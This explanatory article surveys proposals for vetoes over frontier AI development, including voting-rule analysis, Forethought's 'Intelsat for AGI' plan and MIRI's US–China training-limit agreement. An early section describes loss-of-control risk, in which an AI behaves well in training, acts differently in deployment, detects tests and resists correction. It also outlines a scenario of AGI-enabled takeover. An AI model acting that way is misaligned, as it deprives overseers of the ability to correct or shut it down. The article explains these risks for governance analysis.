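# Proposals to give states or publics a veto over frontier AI development

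## What a veto over AI development is, and why it is proposed

Proposals for a veto over frontier AI development would require developers to get an outside party's consent before building such systems. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Depending on the proposal, the outside party is a group of allied governments, a rival power, a national regulator, the public, or a body written into a company's charter. No international body can currently block the development of a frontier model. Companies decide when to start the next one and how large to make it, within any limits their governments set.

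### Training runs and the companies that conduct them

A model acquires its abilities through training, a computation that repeatedly adjusts the strengths of the connections in a large network to improve its outputs. These strengths are numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first stage of training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then train the model further, for instance by rewarding correct answers. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Since January 2025, gains have come increasingly from the later training and from extra computation when models are used, rather than from bigger models alone. A veto that applied only to the first stage would therefore miss much of how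 models now improve.

Researchers usually measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. It estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model, took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

Few organisations can pay for this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power used by five of the top developers, all part of US companies, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The order of the top two is uncertain because their estimates overlap. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the world's AI computing power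 since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, which ranks second. All other countries together account for less than a fifth.

### Why outsiders want a say

Most people whom a frontier AI system could harm cannot vote in the country that hosts it and do not own shares in the company that builds it. The case for giving them a veto rests mainly on two dangers of AI more capable than today's. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all economically useful cognitive work, though authors use different thresholds. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

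One danger is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues unintended aims and people can no longer correct it or switch it off. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, trace this danger to the way developers train models. Training rewards what a system does but reveals little about why it does it. Because many different goals can produce the same good behaviour, a system that behaves well in training may act differently once it is in use. Testing is a weak safeguard because frontier models can often tell when they are being tested. Because power and resources help with almost any goal, a capable system with the wrong goal would also have reason to resist correction.

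Researchers disagree about how likely this is. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers gave at least even odds that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. They also quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that the risk is large or that it is zero. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), by the developer OpenAI, lists autonomy and alignment (whether a system pursues the goals its makers intend) among the concerns that current systems raise. OpenAI also sees early signs of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up the development of AI.

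The other danger is that whoever is ahead could dominate everyone else, even if the AI doesn't malfunction. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a working note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how this could happen. The project that first builds AGI chooses what instructions the AI follows, so by default the project's governing board controls it. If AGI then leads quickly to superintelligence, the board would have abilities that nobody else has. It might automate most of an economy, quickly raise an army, disarm its rivals and sabotage their AI projects. The project would then be a world government in practice, and would share power only if it chose to.

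All of this depends on AI progress being fast, sustained and concentrated in one place. Forethought calls this scenario speculative and also lists the opposite outcome, in which bottlenecks slow progress and competitors soon catch up. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues discuss, doubts that even a superintelligence could easily overcome the countermeasures of a nuclear-armed state. For now the lead is short, at least by one measure. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that the best model with freely downloadable weights matches the cyber capabilities that the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. But *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes growing fears that the leading companies are close to AI that can train its own successor unaided, which some people expect as soon as next summer. A half-year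 lead would then matter much more.

A company or state that shares these worries might still press on, because stopping alone may only let a rival win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models this reasoning mathematically. It assumes that the second competitor to deploy AGI has no chance of controlling it. Even a poor chance of control is then better than none, so each competitor deploys earlier than a planner acting for everyone would. Much of this result follows from the assumption, but the model does show why advocates of a veto do not want to leave the timing to the competitors.

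### Who can block what

A veto is the power of one party, acting alone, to stop a decision. Sometimes the rules grant it explicitly, as they do for each permanent member of the UN Security Council and for a regulator whose licence a company must obtain. A veto can also result from a voting threshold. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) points out that changes to the International Monetary Fund's founding articles need 85% of the votes, and that the United States is the only member with enough votes to block them by itself.

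Suppose five states sit on a council that votes on AI training runs. State A has 40 votes, B and C have 20 each, and D and E have 10 each. A decision needs a set share of all 100 votes, so abstaining has the same effect as voting no.

| Rule | Votes needed to pass | Who can block alone | Smallest groups that can block together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | More than 50 | Nobody | A with any other state; B and C with either D or E |
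| Two thirds | At least 67 | A | B and C; or D and E with either B or C |
| Unanimity | All 100 | Every state | None needed |

Under a simple majority, A needs an ally to stop a decision. A two-thirds rule is a supermajority, a required share above one half, and it gives A a veto because the other four states have only 60 votes between them. B and C together form a blocking minority, a group too small to pass a decision but large enough to stop one. D and E gain very little, because their combined 20 votes can't stop a decision unless B or C joins them.

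So raising the threshold gives the first veto to the largest member, which in an AI project may well be the one the others want to restrain. One remedy is to count states as well as votes. If the council also required four of the five states to agree, any two could block a decision, even D and E. Unanimity goes further and makes the weights irrelevant, because any state can then block a decision, whether it has 10 votes or 40. It also slows decisions and gives a single member more room to demand favours. Governments have often accepted these drawbacks where security is at stake. In a rough survey, Forethought finds unanimity more common in security organisations than elsewhere, with NATO as an example.

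A state can lose its blocking power if the rule that creates it is easy to change. Suppose training runs need two thirds of the council's votes, but a simple majority can amend the council's rules. A and B, with 60 votes, could lower the threshold and then approve the run, which would end the power of B and C, or any other state, to block it. Entrenchment prevents this by making a rule harder to change than ordinary rules, through a special majority or an outsider's consent. The International Monetary Fund entrenches its rules with an 85% requirement, and the World Trade Organization and the World Health Organization also require large majorities for amendments, at 75% and two thirds respectively.

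### What happens when nobody agrees

The effect of a veto depends not only on who can block a decision but also on what happens when they do, which is called the default outcome. The same veto can serve opposite purposes under different defaults.

In the council example, with its two-thirds rule, A is the leading party, the state closest to building AGI. Suppose first that the treaty bans every large training run unless the council approves it. B and C can then stop A's next run by voting no. They do not have to persuade anyone else, and the run stays banned even if the council never meets.

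If the treaty instead allows every run unless the council restricts it, the states hold the same votes and face the same threshold, but they are now voting on a restriction, which A can block alone. The run would go ahead even if B, C, D and E all voted to halt it. If the council required unanimity, any member could stop all development under a default ban, but under default permission A could never be restricted without its own consent. A state that wants to be able to restrain AI development should therefore consider the default before it negotiates its share of the votes.

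*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would have a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the scale of AI training. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft describes thresholds beyond which the parties would monitor or prohibit a training run, so whether a run is allowed by default depends on its size. Defaults also matter when rules are temporary. Forethought recommends that a multinational AGI project start under interim rules, which its members would renegotiate after some years. If those talks fail, whatever rule then applies will benefit someone, and a member that expects to be far ahead by that date has little reason to agree quickly.

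Without any treaty, the default is permission. A breakdown in negotiations leaves every developer free to carry on.

### Why a promise to share control may not last

The best time to agree on a veto is before anyone knows who will need it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) illustrates this with a possible bargain between the United States and China. Each would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources after superintelligence to a 20% chance of having all of it, so in principle both could promise now to share if they win. Once superintelligence exists, the winner no longer has an incentive to keep that promise.

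This is a commitment problem, in which others do not believe a promise because the party making it will later be strong enough to benefit from breaking it. A leader's promise to share control is least reliable once the leader has pulled ahead, which is when the others need it. Before then, the others can hold the leader back themselves, because some make equipment that its chip factories depend on and some have nuclear weapons. If AGI frees the leader from these constraints, the others will have only the written agreement to rely on.

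Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, analysed the general problem without considering AI. A state that is weak today but growing must offer its rival enough to keep the peace, including a promise of future concessions. Once it has grown, it may want to break that promise. If the shift in power is large and rapid enough, it will certainly want to, and the rival, foreseeing this, does better to fight while it still can. In the AI case, the growing state is the leading party, and its rival might turn to sabotage or a chip embargo instead of war. The danger therefore begins before anyone violates a veto agreement, because states that expect a violation have reason to act first.

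Powell's argument depends on the shift in power being large and quick. If the leader gains slowly, the others can keep adjusting their terms, and self-interest might be enough to sustain a veto. So people who expect gradual AI progress have less reason to worry about the commitment problem than people who expect one project to leap ahead within months. Better inspection would not necessarily solve the problem. In the race model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, verification slows the competitors while they are developing AGI but introduces instability in the final stage, when one of them can break out. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that advanced AI could make treaties easier to enforce, but that would help only if the tools arrived, and the parties trusted them, before one side had won.

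### Four questions for any proposal

The proposals differ in many details, but most of the important differences are in who holds the veto, which decision it covers, what happens by default, and what stops the leader from ignoring it.

A veto may in practice belong to someone other than the body the proposal names. A public veto, for instance, may belong to whoever words the referendum or judges whether the public has consented. The veto can cover the start of a training run, the release of a model or its weights, the instructions that the AI follows, or an amendment to the rules. Some designs deliberately limit which decisions it covers. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) would give America's partners meaningful influence over relatively few decisions and leave the United States to run the project day to day. The choice of decisions has large consequences because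 developers also use models inside their own companies, where outsiders know little about them. A veto over public release would leave a developer free to use an unreleased model to help build the next one.

To stop the leader, a proposal can rely on courts, the threat of retaliation, or physical control of something the leader needs. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes physical control. The project's data centres would have kill switches within reach of every founding member's leadership, and several countries would each hold part of the encrypted weights, in case the United States tried to take full control after the project had built AGI.

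## The "Intelsat for AGI" plan: a US-led project that needs allied consent for major decisions

Allied states could gain a say over frontier AI by building it jointly with the United States. In January 2026 Forethought published a plan for such a project by the philosopher William MacAskill, who calls it "Intelsat for AGI" after the international organisation that set up the first global network of communications satellites. The United States would hold most of the votes and run the project from day to day, but a short list of major decisions would need its partners' consent. How far this would restrain the United States depends on details of the voting rule, some of which MacAskill leaves open.

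### Members and shares

The project would have nine founding members. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand qualify because they already share secrets through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany qualify because advanced chip production depends on them, which gives them bargaining power. Chip production also depends on Taiwan, but Forethought's plan leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to take part. MacAskill does not propose China as a founder because he presumes that the United States would refuse. Taiwan and China could both join later as ordinary members.

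Members would invest in the project in return for equity, which would give them a share of the profits and votes in proportion to their stake. The United States would hold 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that don't train frontier models without permission or attack members. Half of this 10% would be split equally among those countries and half according to population. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other countries, companies and individuals to pay for successive training runs. Companies and individuals would get a share of the profits but no votes.

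In exchange, members would agree not to train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP unless the project approved the run. This limit, which the project could change, is about twice Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4. Members would also have to accept oversight of approved runs, to verify that the model was not gaining the ability to automate much of AI research. If a country outside the project crossed the limit without permission, it would lose its share of the profits and its access to the project's models, and members would stop all AI-related trade with it.

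The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the work. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, and eventually build superintelligence.

### Which decisions need the allies

MacAskill took the idea of a dominant but limited partner from Intelsat's founding treaty of 1964. Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists the American share of the votes as 61%, although Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives it as 60.1%. The governing committee had to aim for unanimity. If it failed, a majority could settle most matters, so the United States could decide them alone. On fourteen important matters, including the type of satellite system, the budget,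 large contracts and launches, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's vote by at least 12.5. If the committee had not decided one of those four within 60 days, the margin fell to 8.5 for decisions needed to get the first satellites working. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5 votes, so if those three sided with the United States, the European members could delay such a decision but not block it. In practice, the committee made most of its decisions unanimously.

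For the AGI project, Forethought's draft treaty lists nine major decisions:

- which company develops AGI for the project
- what limits to place on the AI's constitution, the document that governs its behaviour (for example, to prevent it from being loyal to one country or person)
- when to deploy a model
- when to release a model's weights
- whether to pass intellectual property to private companies
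- whether to turn away a would-be member that is willing to invest and follow the rules
- whether a non-member is in good standing
- amendments to the treaty
- enforcement of the project's agreements

Every other decision, including whether to start a training run, needs only a simple majority, which the United States has by itself. The allies could therefore block the project from deploying a new model but not from building one. MacAskill does not define deployment, so it is unclear whether they could also stop the project from using a new model internally to build the next one.

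The allies would have one indirect way to restrict training. The project must follow a responsible scaling policy approved by a supermajority of the votes. Such a policy ties the development of more capable models to stronger safeguards. Allies with enough votes to block the policy could insist that it require a halt whenever a model fails certain tests. But the draft has no default if no policy wins a supermajority. If training cannot begin without an approved policy, the allies can hold out for strict terms; otherwise, the United States has little reason to accept them. Even under a strict policy, the American majority would decide whether a particular training run complies, unless the policy assigns that decision to someone else.

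Approving a member's own training run above 10²⁷ FLOP isn't a major decision either, so the United States could forbid a large run in Germany, or permit one by an American company, against the wishes of every other member. The allies have no equivalent power over the project's runs.

Enforcement is on the list, but this may protect the United States more than the allies. The other members could never hold more than 48% of the equity, so they could not reach two thirds without American votes, and the draft has no rule against a member voting on its own conduct. If the United States broke the agreement, its partners could not rely on a vote and would need other safeguards, such as the plan's kill switches and divided model weights.

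### Who could block a major decision

Forethought's plan contains two versions of the rule for major decisions. In MacAskill's summary, a decision needs two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. In his draft treaty, it needs only two thirds of the votes. The difference could determine whether the allies have a veto.

If votes alone count, the outcome depends on whether the total used for the two-thirds threshold includes equity owned by companies, which carries no votes. It is also unclear whether the 10% for countries in good standing carries votes. The summary limits voting to countries, which could include them, but the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and these countries might not be members.

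| Who votes, and which equity counts towards the total | US share of the total | Who must join the US to reach two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| Companies own the 23%; founders and countries in good standing vote; only voting equity counts | 52 of 77 (67.5%) | Nobody |
| Companies own the 23%; only founders vote; only voting equity counts | 52 of 67 (77.6%) | Nobody |
| Only founders vote; all equity counts | 52 of 100 (52%) | All eight allies |
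| Countries own the 23%; all equity votes and counts | 52 of 100 (52%) | Countries with about 14.7 votes between them |

If companies buy all the equity on sale and only voting equity counts, the United States can pass every major decision alone. It could deploy any model it liked and amend the treaty, because amendments follow the same rule.

The opposite happens if all equity counts but only the founders vote. The nine founders together hold 67%, barely more than the two thirds they need. If the eight allies hold equal shares, each has about 1.9%. When one of them withholds its votes, the total drops to about 65.1% and the decision fails. New Zealand, or any other founder with more than a third of a percent of the equity, could then block the deployment of a superintelligent system by itself.

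If other countries buy the whole 23% and every share carries votes, the founding allies lose this power. They would have only 15 of the roughly 33.4 votes needed to block a decision, and the United States could seek the 14.7 extra votes it needs from the new shareholders instead. If companies bought the shares, the United States might not need anyone's consent.

If only voting equity counts and countries in good standing vote, the United States has two thirds of the total as long as all other countries together hold 26 points or fewer. The founding allies and the countries in good standing start with 25, so the rule would restrain the United States only after other countries had bought more than one further point. Because the project would sell its equity in stages, the United States could decide alone at the beginning, when the project chooses its developer and writes the first limits on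 the AI's constitution.

Requiring the agreement of two thirds of the founders removes all of these complications. Two thirds of nine is six, so the United States would need five of its eight allies no matter who owned the shares. Any four founders could block a decision, such as the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The whole Five Eyes alliance, including the United States, would be one founder short of approving a deployment. This second condition would give the allies a dependable veto, but it is missing from the treaty text. It would also have to cover amendments, which are not among the major decisions listed in the summary. Otherwise, members with two thirds of the votes could delete it.

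Intelsat's rule didn't have this weakness. Decisions required more votes than the largest member held, so the United States always needed votes from others, however large its share became.

A vote also gives a country less influence if it has no seat on the project's board of governors, and only countries that provide more than 1% of the investment would get one. Eight allies investing equal amounts would each qualify, but if they divided their 15% according to the size of their economies, New Zealand would probably fall short. The countries in good standing would receive their equity without investing, and even India's share of their 10% would be only about 1%.

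### The case for a coalition

MacAskill compares the project with three alternatives: an American government project, private companies under regulation, and a project led by the United Nations. He thinks a UN project would be more legitimate but much less feasible, partly because it could get stuck in the Security Council. The other two alternatives seem more likely to happen. His main arguments for a coalition are that it could slow down more easily than competing companies and would carry less risk of dictatorship than a project run by one government.

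The first argument is that a near-monopoly would let the project pause at a dangerous point. If its members pool their money and chips and forbid large training runs elsewhere, the project should have a long enough lead to stop for a few months and still be ahead. The drawback is that AGI would arrive sooner, because the project would get its lead by training larger models. MacAskill accepts this because he expects AI systems to do most safety research once they are good enough, so he values an extra month after that point more than an extra month now.

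This argument supports a monopoly more than it supports an allied veto. A lead makes a pause safer, but under the plan's voting rule the United States would mostly control the decision to pause. If the lead turned out shorter than expected, the larger training runs would have sped up development without making a pause much safer.

The risk of dictatorship is a better reason for a veto. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) illustrates this with a simple model, which assumes a 20% chance that the leader of a democracy would try to turn the AGI project into an autocracy. If one leader controls the project, the risk is 20%. If four leaders would have to conspire, and their inclinations are independent, the risk falls to 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

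When the model is applied to the plan, the risk depends heavily on the voting rule. If the United States can pass major decisions alone, the risk is still 20%, because one leader is enough. If six founders must agree, it falls to about one in 16,000. The second figure should not be taken literally, because allied leaders may belong to the same political movement or depend on the United States for their defence, and so could all agree for the same reason. Ebenezer Dukakis, a reader who commented on the note, makes the related objection that people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their opponents at home, so the members' politics could start to behave like those of one country and fail together. The model also covers only attempts that need the other members' votes, which excludes a government simply seizing the data centres.

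Another reader doubts that AI would be safer under governments than under companies, because elected officials have never had the chance to gain so much power so quickly, and an AI under their control might end up serving only a few of them. This reader would rather train AI across many small computers with many owners, but concedes that this may not be possible now.

MacAskill and Hadshar also defend leaving most of the world out. They value a range of moral views among those in charge, and they measure the gain by orders of magnitude. Moving from one ruler to a coalition that represents a hundred million people multiplies the number represented by a hundred million, while expanding the coalition to represent all eight billion multiplies it by only eighty. They add that a global electorate might be less attached to democracy, citing a survey across 24 countries in which 64% of respondents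 approved of government by a strong leader or by the armed forces, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project.

This reasoning is about how good the long-term future would be, and it offers little to people in countries without a vote. The plan offers these countries money, access to AI models and a promise that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. They would have no way to enforce that promise once the project was far ahead, so they would face the same commitment problem with the project that the allies face with the United States.

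MacAskill and Hadshar want voting shares to be fixed and weighted. If votes followed population, a country could gain power after AGI by creating large numbers of digital citizens. If every country had one vote, around a hundred small countries would each have at least a hundred times as much voting power per person as the United States. They admit that fixed shares could become very unrepresentative as populations change, which is one reason they want the first arrangement to be temporary.

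### Why the United States might agree

The United States once shared control of a technology it could have built alone. According to Forethought's history of Intelsat, Comsat, the company Congress had created to run the satellite system, raised $200 million from investors and ordered the first satellite before the 1964 treaty existed. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology. The American government still chose an international organisation. It wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and imposing a system on them would have worked against that aim. It also wanted to prevent the telephone company AT&T from building a system that served only rich countries. It needed some cooperation in any case, because other countries had to build ground stations or at least allow them.

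Forethought's plan lists several benefits to the United States of including allies in an AGI project: help with costs, foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. Allies could also put pressure on the United States. Countries in the chip supply chain could refuse to sell it the machines it needs, or sell them to China instead. Allies could close their markets to American AI, bar their citizens from working on it, or start a joint project of their own, as European countries did when they created Airbus to compete with Boeing. MacAskill suggests that a small group of allies agree on a common position before they approach Washington.

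He concedes that many of these threats look unlikely today, but thinks they would become more believable if governments came to expect superintelligence soon and feared losing all their power to whoever built it. He also argues that the threats need not be very credible, because the plan asks so little of the United States. That is a reasonable point about feasibility, but asking for so little also limits what the allies can gain. Writing the founders' veto into the treaty would protect them much better, though they would probably have to push harder to get it.

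The two cases also differ in how the balance of power was likely to change. In the 1960s everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the allies accepted an interim treaty that favoured the United States in return for a promise to renegotiate. The allies gained from this, because the permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share of the votes at 40%. Forethought's draft treaty copies this two-stage arrangement and requires permanent terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first.

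But AGI might widen the American lead, in which case the allies would renegotiate when they had the least to bargain with. MacAskill's definition makes this more likely, because he counts AI as AGI only when it can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human workers at any level of expertise. The project could become extremely powerful before it met that standard and the five years began. The draft also has no rule for what happens if the talks fail. Under the 1964 treaty, the interim terms stayed in force until permanent ones replaced them. If the project adopted the same rule, the United States could keep its 52% by refusing every new offer.

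Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to trade away future influence if it expects its dominance to increase. It also notes that AGI would matter far more to armed forces than communications satellites did. In the satellite era, the armed forces built separate systems for their secrets, which made it easier to share the civilian one. But the United States depends on its allies more now than it did then, because it needs Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese chip factories. Allies could lose this leverage once the United States had enough chips to build AGI or could make them at home, so an ally that wants a veto should ask for it before then.

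### Doubts and objections

MacAskill describes his plan as work in progress from a line of research he doesn't currently plan to continue, and he expects many of the details to be wrong. He wrote it so that a good design would exist if political opinion suddenly shifted. He worries mainly that the project would be bureaucratic, make poor decisions and concentrate too much power compared with well-regulated private development. In a footnote in a forum version of the plan, Forethought adds that he has become "more hesitant" since he first wrote it. He now thinks it more likely that automating AI research would speed up progress only moderately, and that companies would solve the alignment problem for ordinary commercial reasons. Both changes weaken the case for putting all development in one place.

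One reader on the forum LessWrong, where Forethought also posted the plan, called it "a permanent world dictatorship by Five Eyes". The reader argued that the United States could decide ordinary matters with its 52% and the Five Eyes countries could decide everything else with 67%, and doubted that China, Europe, South America or the Middle East would accept that. The reader is right about ordinary decisions. However, the 67% belongs to all nine founders, and the Five Eyes countries could not satisfy the second condition alone. Under the draft treaty's weaker rule, the United States might not need the other four Five Eyes countries even for major decisions.

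MacAskill agrees that the membership is unrepresentative, and calls it unjust to most of the world's population. He argues that the United States would not accept less influence, so the realistic alternative is that it decides everything. The rest of his case depends on this prediction about American politics. The plan gives the United States too much influence if it would accept a smaller share, and leaves the allies with very little if it would not accept even the founders' veto.

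A second reader asked what to learn from the Baruch Plan, the failed 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, now that the United States and China seem to have begun an AI race. MacAskill proposes winning the race by a wide margin and paying rivals to stay out. But China might see an American-led monopoly as a reason to race harder.

A third reader defended the plan against the charge that it concentrates power, arguing that private development carries the same danger because one company may pull far ahead of the rest. Even if several companies keep pace with one another, their chief executives might all be American and share similar views, so they would restrain one another less than a group of national leaders would. The reply is fair if the leaders do share control, which again requires the second condition.

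### A convention before the decisive moment

MacAskill has also proposed an "AGI Convention", a looser arrangement than a joint project, which Rose Hadshar discusses in an interview for Forethought's podcast. The United States would promise in advance to pause frontier development for one month when AI reached a certain threshold. A panel of experts would decide when AI had reached it, using guidelines such as benchmark results and economic data. During the month, countries that had verifiably paused their own frontier development could send delegates to help draft treaties. The treaties might cover limits on further AI development, access to powerful models, new weapons and the protection of democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police.

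The timing is meant to ease the commitment problem. In a note on the convention, Forethought places the threshold late enough for politicians to take the danger seriously, but early enough that no country is yet far more powerful than the others, so other countries' threats would still be credible. In return for the pause, the United States would face less risk that rivals would steal its models, interrupt its supplies or attack.

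Delegates would have a voice at the convention but no veto. MacAskill expects that the United States would probably still make the final decisions, and he considers a stronger role for other countries much less feasible. He addresses the objection that the treaties would soon be worthless because the United States would have all the power anyway. He replies that it might keep its word, or that the treaties could require further development to take place in an international project. The second option would again mean a joint project, which would need a voting rule.

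The plan also needs the leader to be well ahead. A one-month pause would use up half of a two-month lead but only a small part of a one-year lead. MacAskill expects a lead of more than a month but admits that he could be wrong. A reader of the note pointed out that the experts might declare too early that the threshold had been reached, or that governments might wait for an intelligence explosion that never came while the dangers of slower progress built up. The convention could extend the pause if it needed more time, but the United States would have promised only the first month, and the other delegates could not stop it from resuming after that.

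## A US–China agreement in which either side can refuse a training run

MIRI's draft agreement would give China a veto, unlike the "Intelsat" plan, which gives America's allies a say over some decisions but gives China none. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and three colleagues published in November 2025, describes a worldwide halt to the development of more capable AI, led by the United States and China. Neither country could relax the halt without the other's consent, and it would last until people knew how to build superintelligence safely, which the team thinks could take decades. The team offers the draft as an example of what governments might sign if they came to share its fear that superintelligence would kill everyone. MIRI published a shorter summary in May 2026.

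### Three sizes of training run

The agreement bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP of computation. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site, and either side can refuse or demand changes. Smaller runs need no approval or report. Sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

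| Size of pre-training run | Status | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²¹ FLOP | Free | Nobody, on grounds of size |
| 3 × 10²³ FLOP | Needs both inspectors' approval | The United States or China, acting alone |
| 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | The ban applies unless the agreement's technical staff grant an exception, which either power can veto |

These limits are far below current practice. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 500 times as much computation as the level at which the ban applies, and the largest run in the table is about the size of the one that produced DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025. MIRI would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so the draft uses computation as a stand-in and leaves a margin for error.

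The table covers pre-training, the first stage of building a model. Further training of an existing model is restricted more strictly and is banned above 10²³ FLOP, even if both inspectors approve. This closes much of the gap that a veto over pre-training alone would leave. But existing models of any size would stay in use, and developers could get better results from them without the inspectors' approval by using more computation on each answer. MIRI accepts that limits on training are not enough once somebody has trained a model that is dangerous to use.

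Before a run in the middle band, the host government must send a report to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's expert staff. The report includes the training code, the data and the expected size of the run. Inspectors then check that the code uses only techniques from an approved list. The draft sets no deadline for them and does not limit their reasons for refusing. Because the run stays illegal until both sides have signed, China could stop an American run by not answering. The same rule applies in every member country. A run in France would therefore need American and Chinese signatures, but France could not block a run in Texas.

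### A veto over loosening and a veto over tightening

Article III of the draft sets up an Executive Council, which at first has only two members, the United States and China. Both must approve every "proactive" decision. Each can also veto decisions by the technical body, whose Director-General they appoint together.

If the United States wants to raise the ban's threshold from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP, China can veto the change. Amending the agreement also requires both countries' consent, so neither can loosen the rules alone.

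Tightening the thresholds is just as hard. If delay would create a security risk, the Director-General can change a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both powers accept it. It is unclear whether either power could use its general veto to cancel the change sooner. Suppose researchers discover a method that makes a run of 5 × 10²¹ FLOP dangerous. The Director-General lowers the approval threshold from 10²² to 10²¹ FLOP, and China declines to confirm the change. After 30 days the threshold returns to 10²², and developers in every member country can carry out such runs without approval.

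The lapse would matter much less if the Director-General had lowered the threshold for the ban itself, from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP. Runs between those two sizes would again need both inspectors' approval, and the United States could refuse them one at a time. It would have no such fallback for runs below 10²² FLOP, or for the other rules the Director-General can change in an emergency, which set how many chips a country may keep outside monitored sites and which research the agreement restricts.

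A country also has less control over a training run after approving it. The technical body can order a pause if a model shows worrying abilities during training, but each power's veto, read literally, also covers that order. The United States could then veto a pause on an American run, so China would do better to write its conditions into the approval, while it can still refuse the run.

The need for consensus also lets each power block formal accusations against itself. Both powers must agree to a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a site where a country may be hiding something. It seems they must also agree to any finding that a country has broken the rules. MIRI expects each power to rely on its own intelligence services instead, and its proposal would require the technical body to give both powers everything it learns.

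### The earlier draft, in which majorities decided

MIRI's previous version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from September 2025, did not let any state refuse a training run. An international agency would have judged runs in the middle band. If the agency did not respond within 30 days, the run could go ahead, although the agency could extend the deadline. Under the November draft, a run is blocked if there is no response.

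A council of 15 would have overseen the agency, with permanent seats for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten members from across the world's regions elected by other countries. Each member would have had one vote and no veto. If the council had not reached consensus on a threshold within 24 hours, it would have voted.

| Decision | September 2025 draft | November 2025 draft |
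|---|---|---|
| Approve a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The agency | Both powers' inspectors |
| Keep an emergency change after 30 days | Majority of council members voting | Both powers |
| Allow an exception above 10²⁴ FLOP | Two thirds of the council | The technical body, unless either power vetoes it |
| Order a challenge inspection | Majority of the council | Both powers |
| Amend the agreement | Every member country | Both powers |

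With all 15 members voting, eight could raise or lower a threshold. To block a change, the five permanent members would need three more votes, and the United States and China together would need six more. The council could also meet with only ten members present, and six votes would then be enough. Every country in the treaty could veto amendments, however, until the November draft limited that veto to two of them.

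### Why MIRI gives the veto to two states

The MIRI team's main reason is that no agreement can work without both countries. The team estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. It also expects major powers to join only on terms that serve their security and economic interests. They would probably reject a council that could outvote them on their own AI programmes.

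The team also wants rules that can change quickly, which is easier when fewer governments have to agree. This is a good argument for a small council but a weaker one for consensus, because a council of two can't settle a dispute over a threshold while one member objects. The 15-member council could have settled it after a day. The consensus rule makes more sense as a concession needed to get both powers to sign.

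MIRI's draft lets negotiators decide whether the two-member council should admit other states with significant power or leverage over AI development. But each new member would gain a full veto over thresholds and amendments, which gives the first two a reason to admit very few. A new member would not gain inspectors, because the approval rule names only the United States and China.

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to wartime alliances to explain why two rivals would share control. Britain and the United States fought beside the Soviet Union against Germany, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to resist Japan. MIRI imagines a similar situation in which one power is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, and the other has enough doubt to hesitate.

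These examples show that enemies can cooperate, but none of the coalitions MIRI lists lasted more than ten years, and MIRI acknowledges that such coalitions end when the threat does. The AI agreement might have to last for decades. It is also much harder for governments to agree about the danger from AI than about an invading army. If one government decided that AI had become safe and the other did not, the more worried government could use its veto to keep the halt in place, and the other would have to decide whether to accept that.

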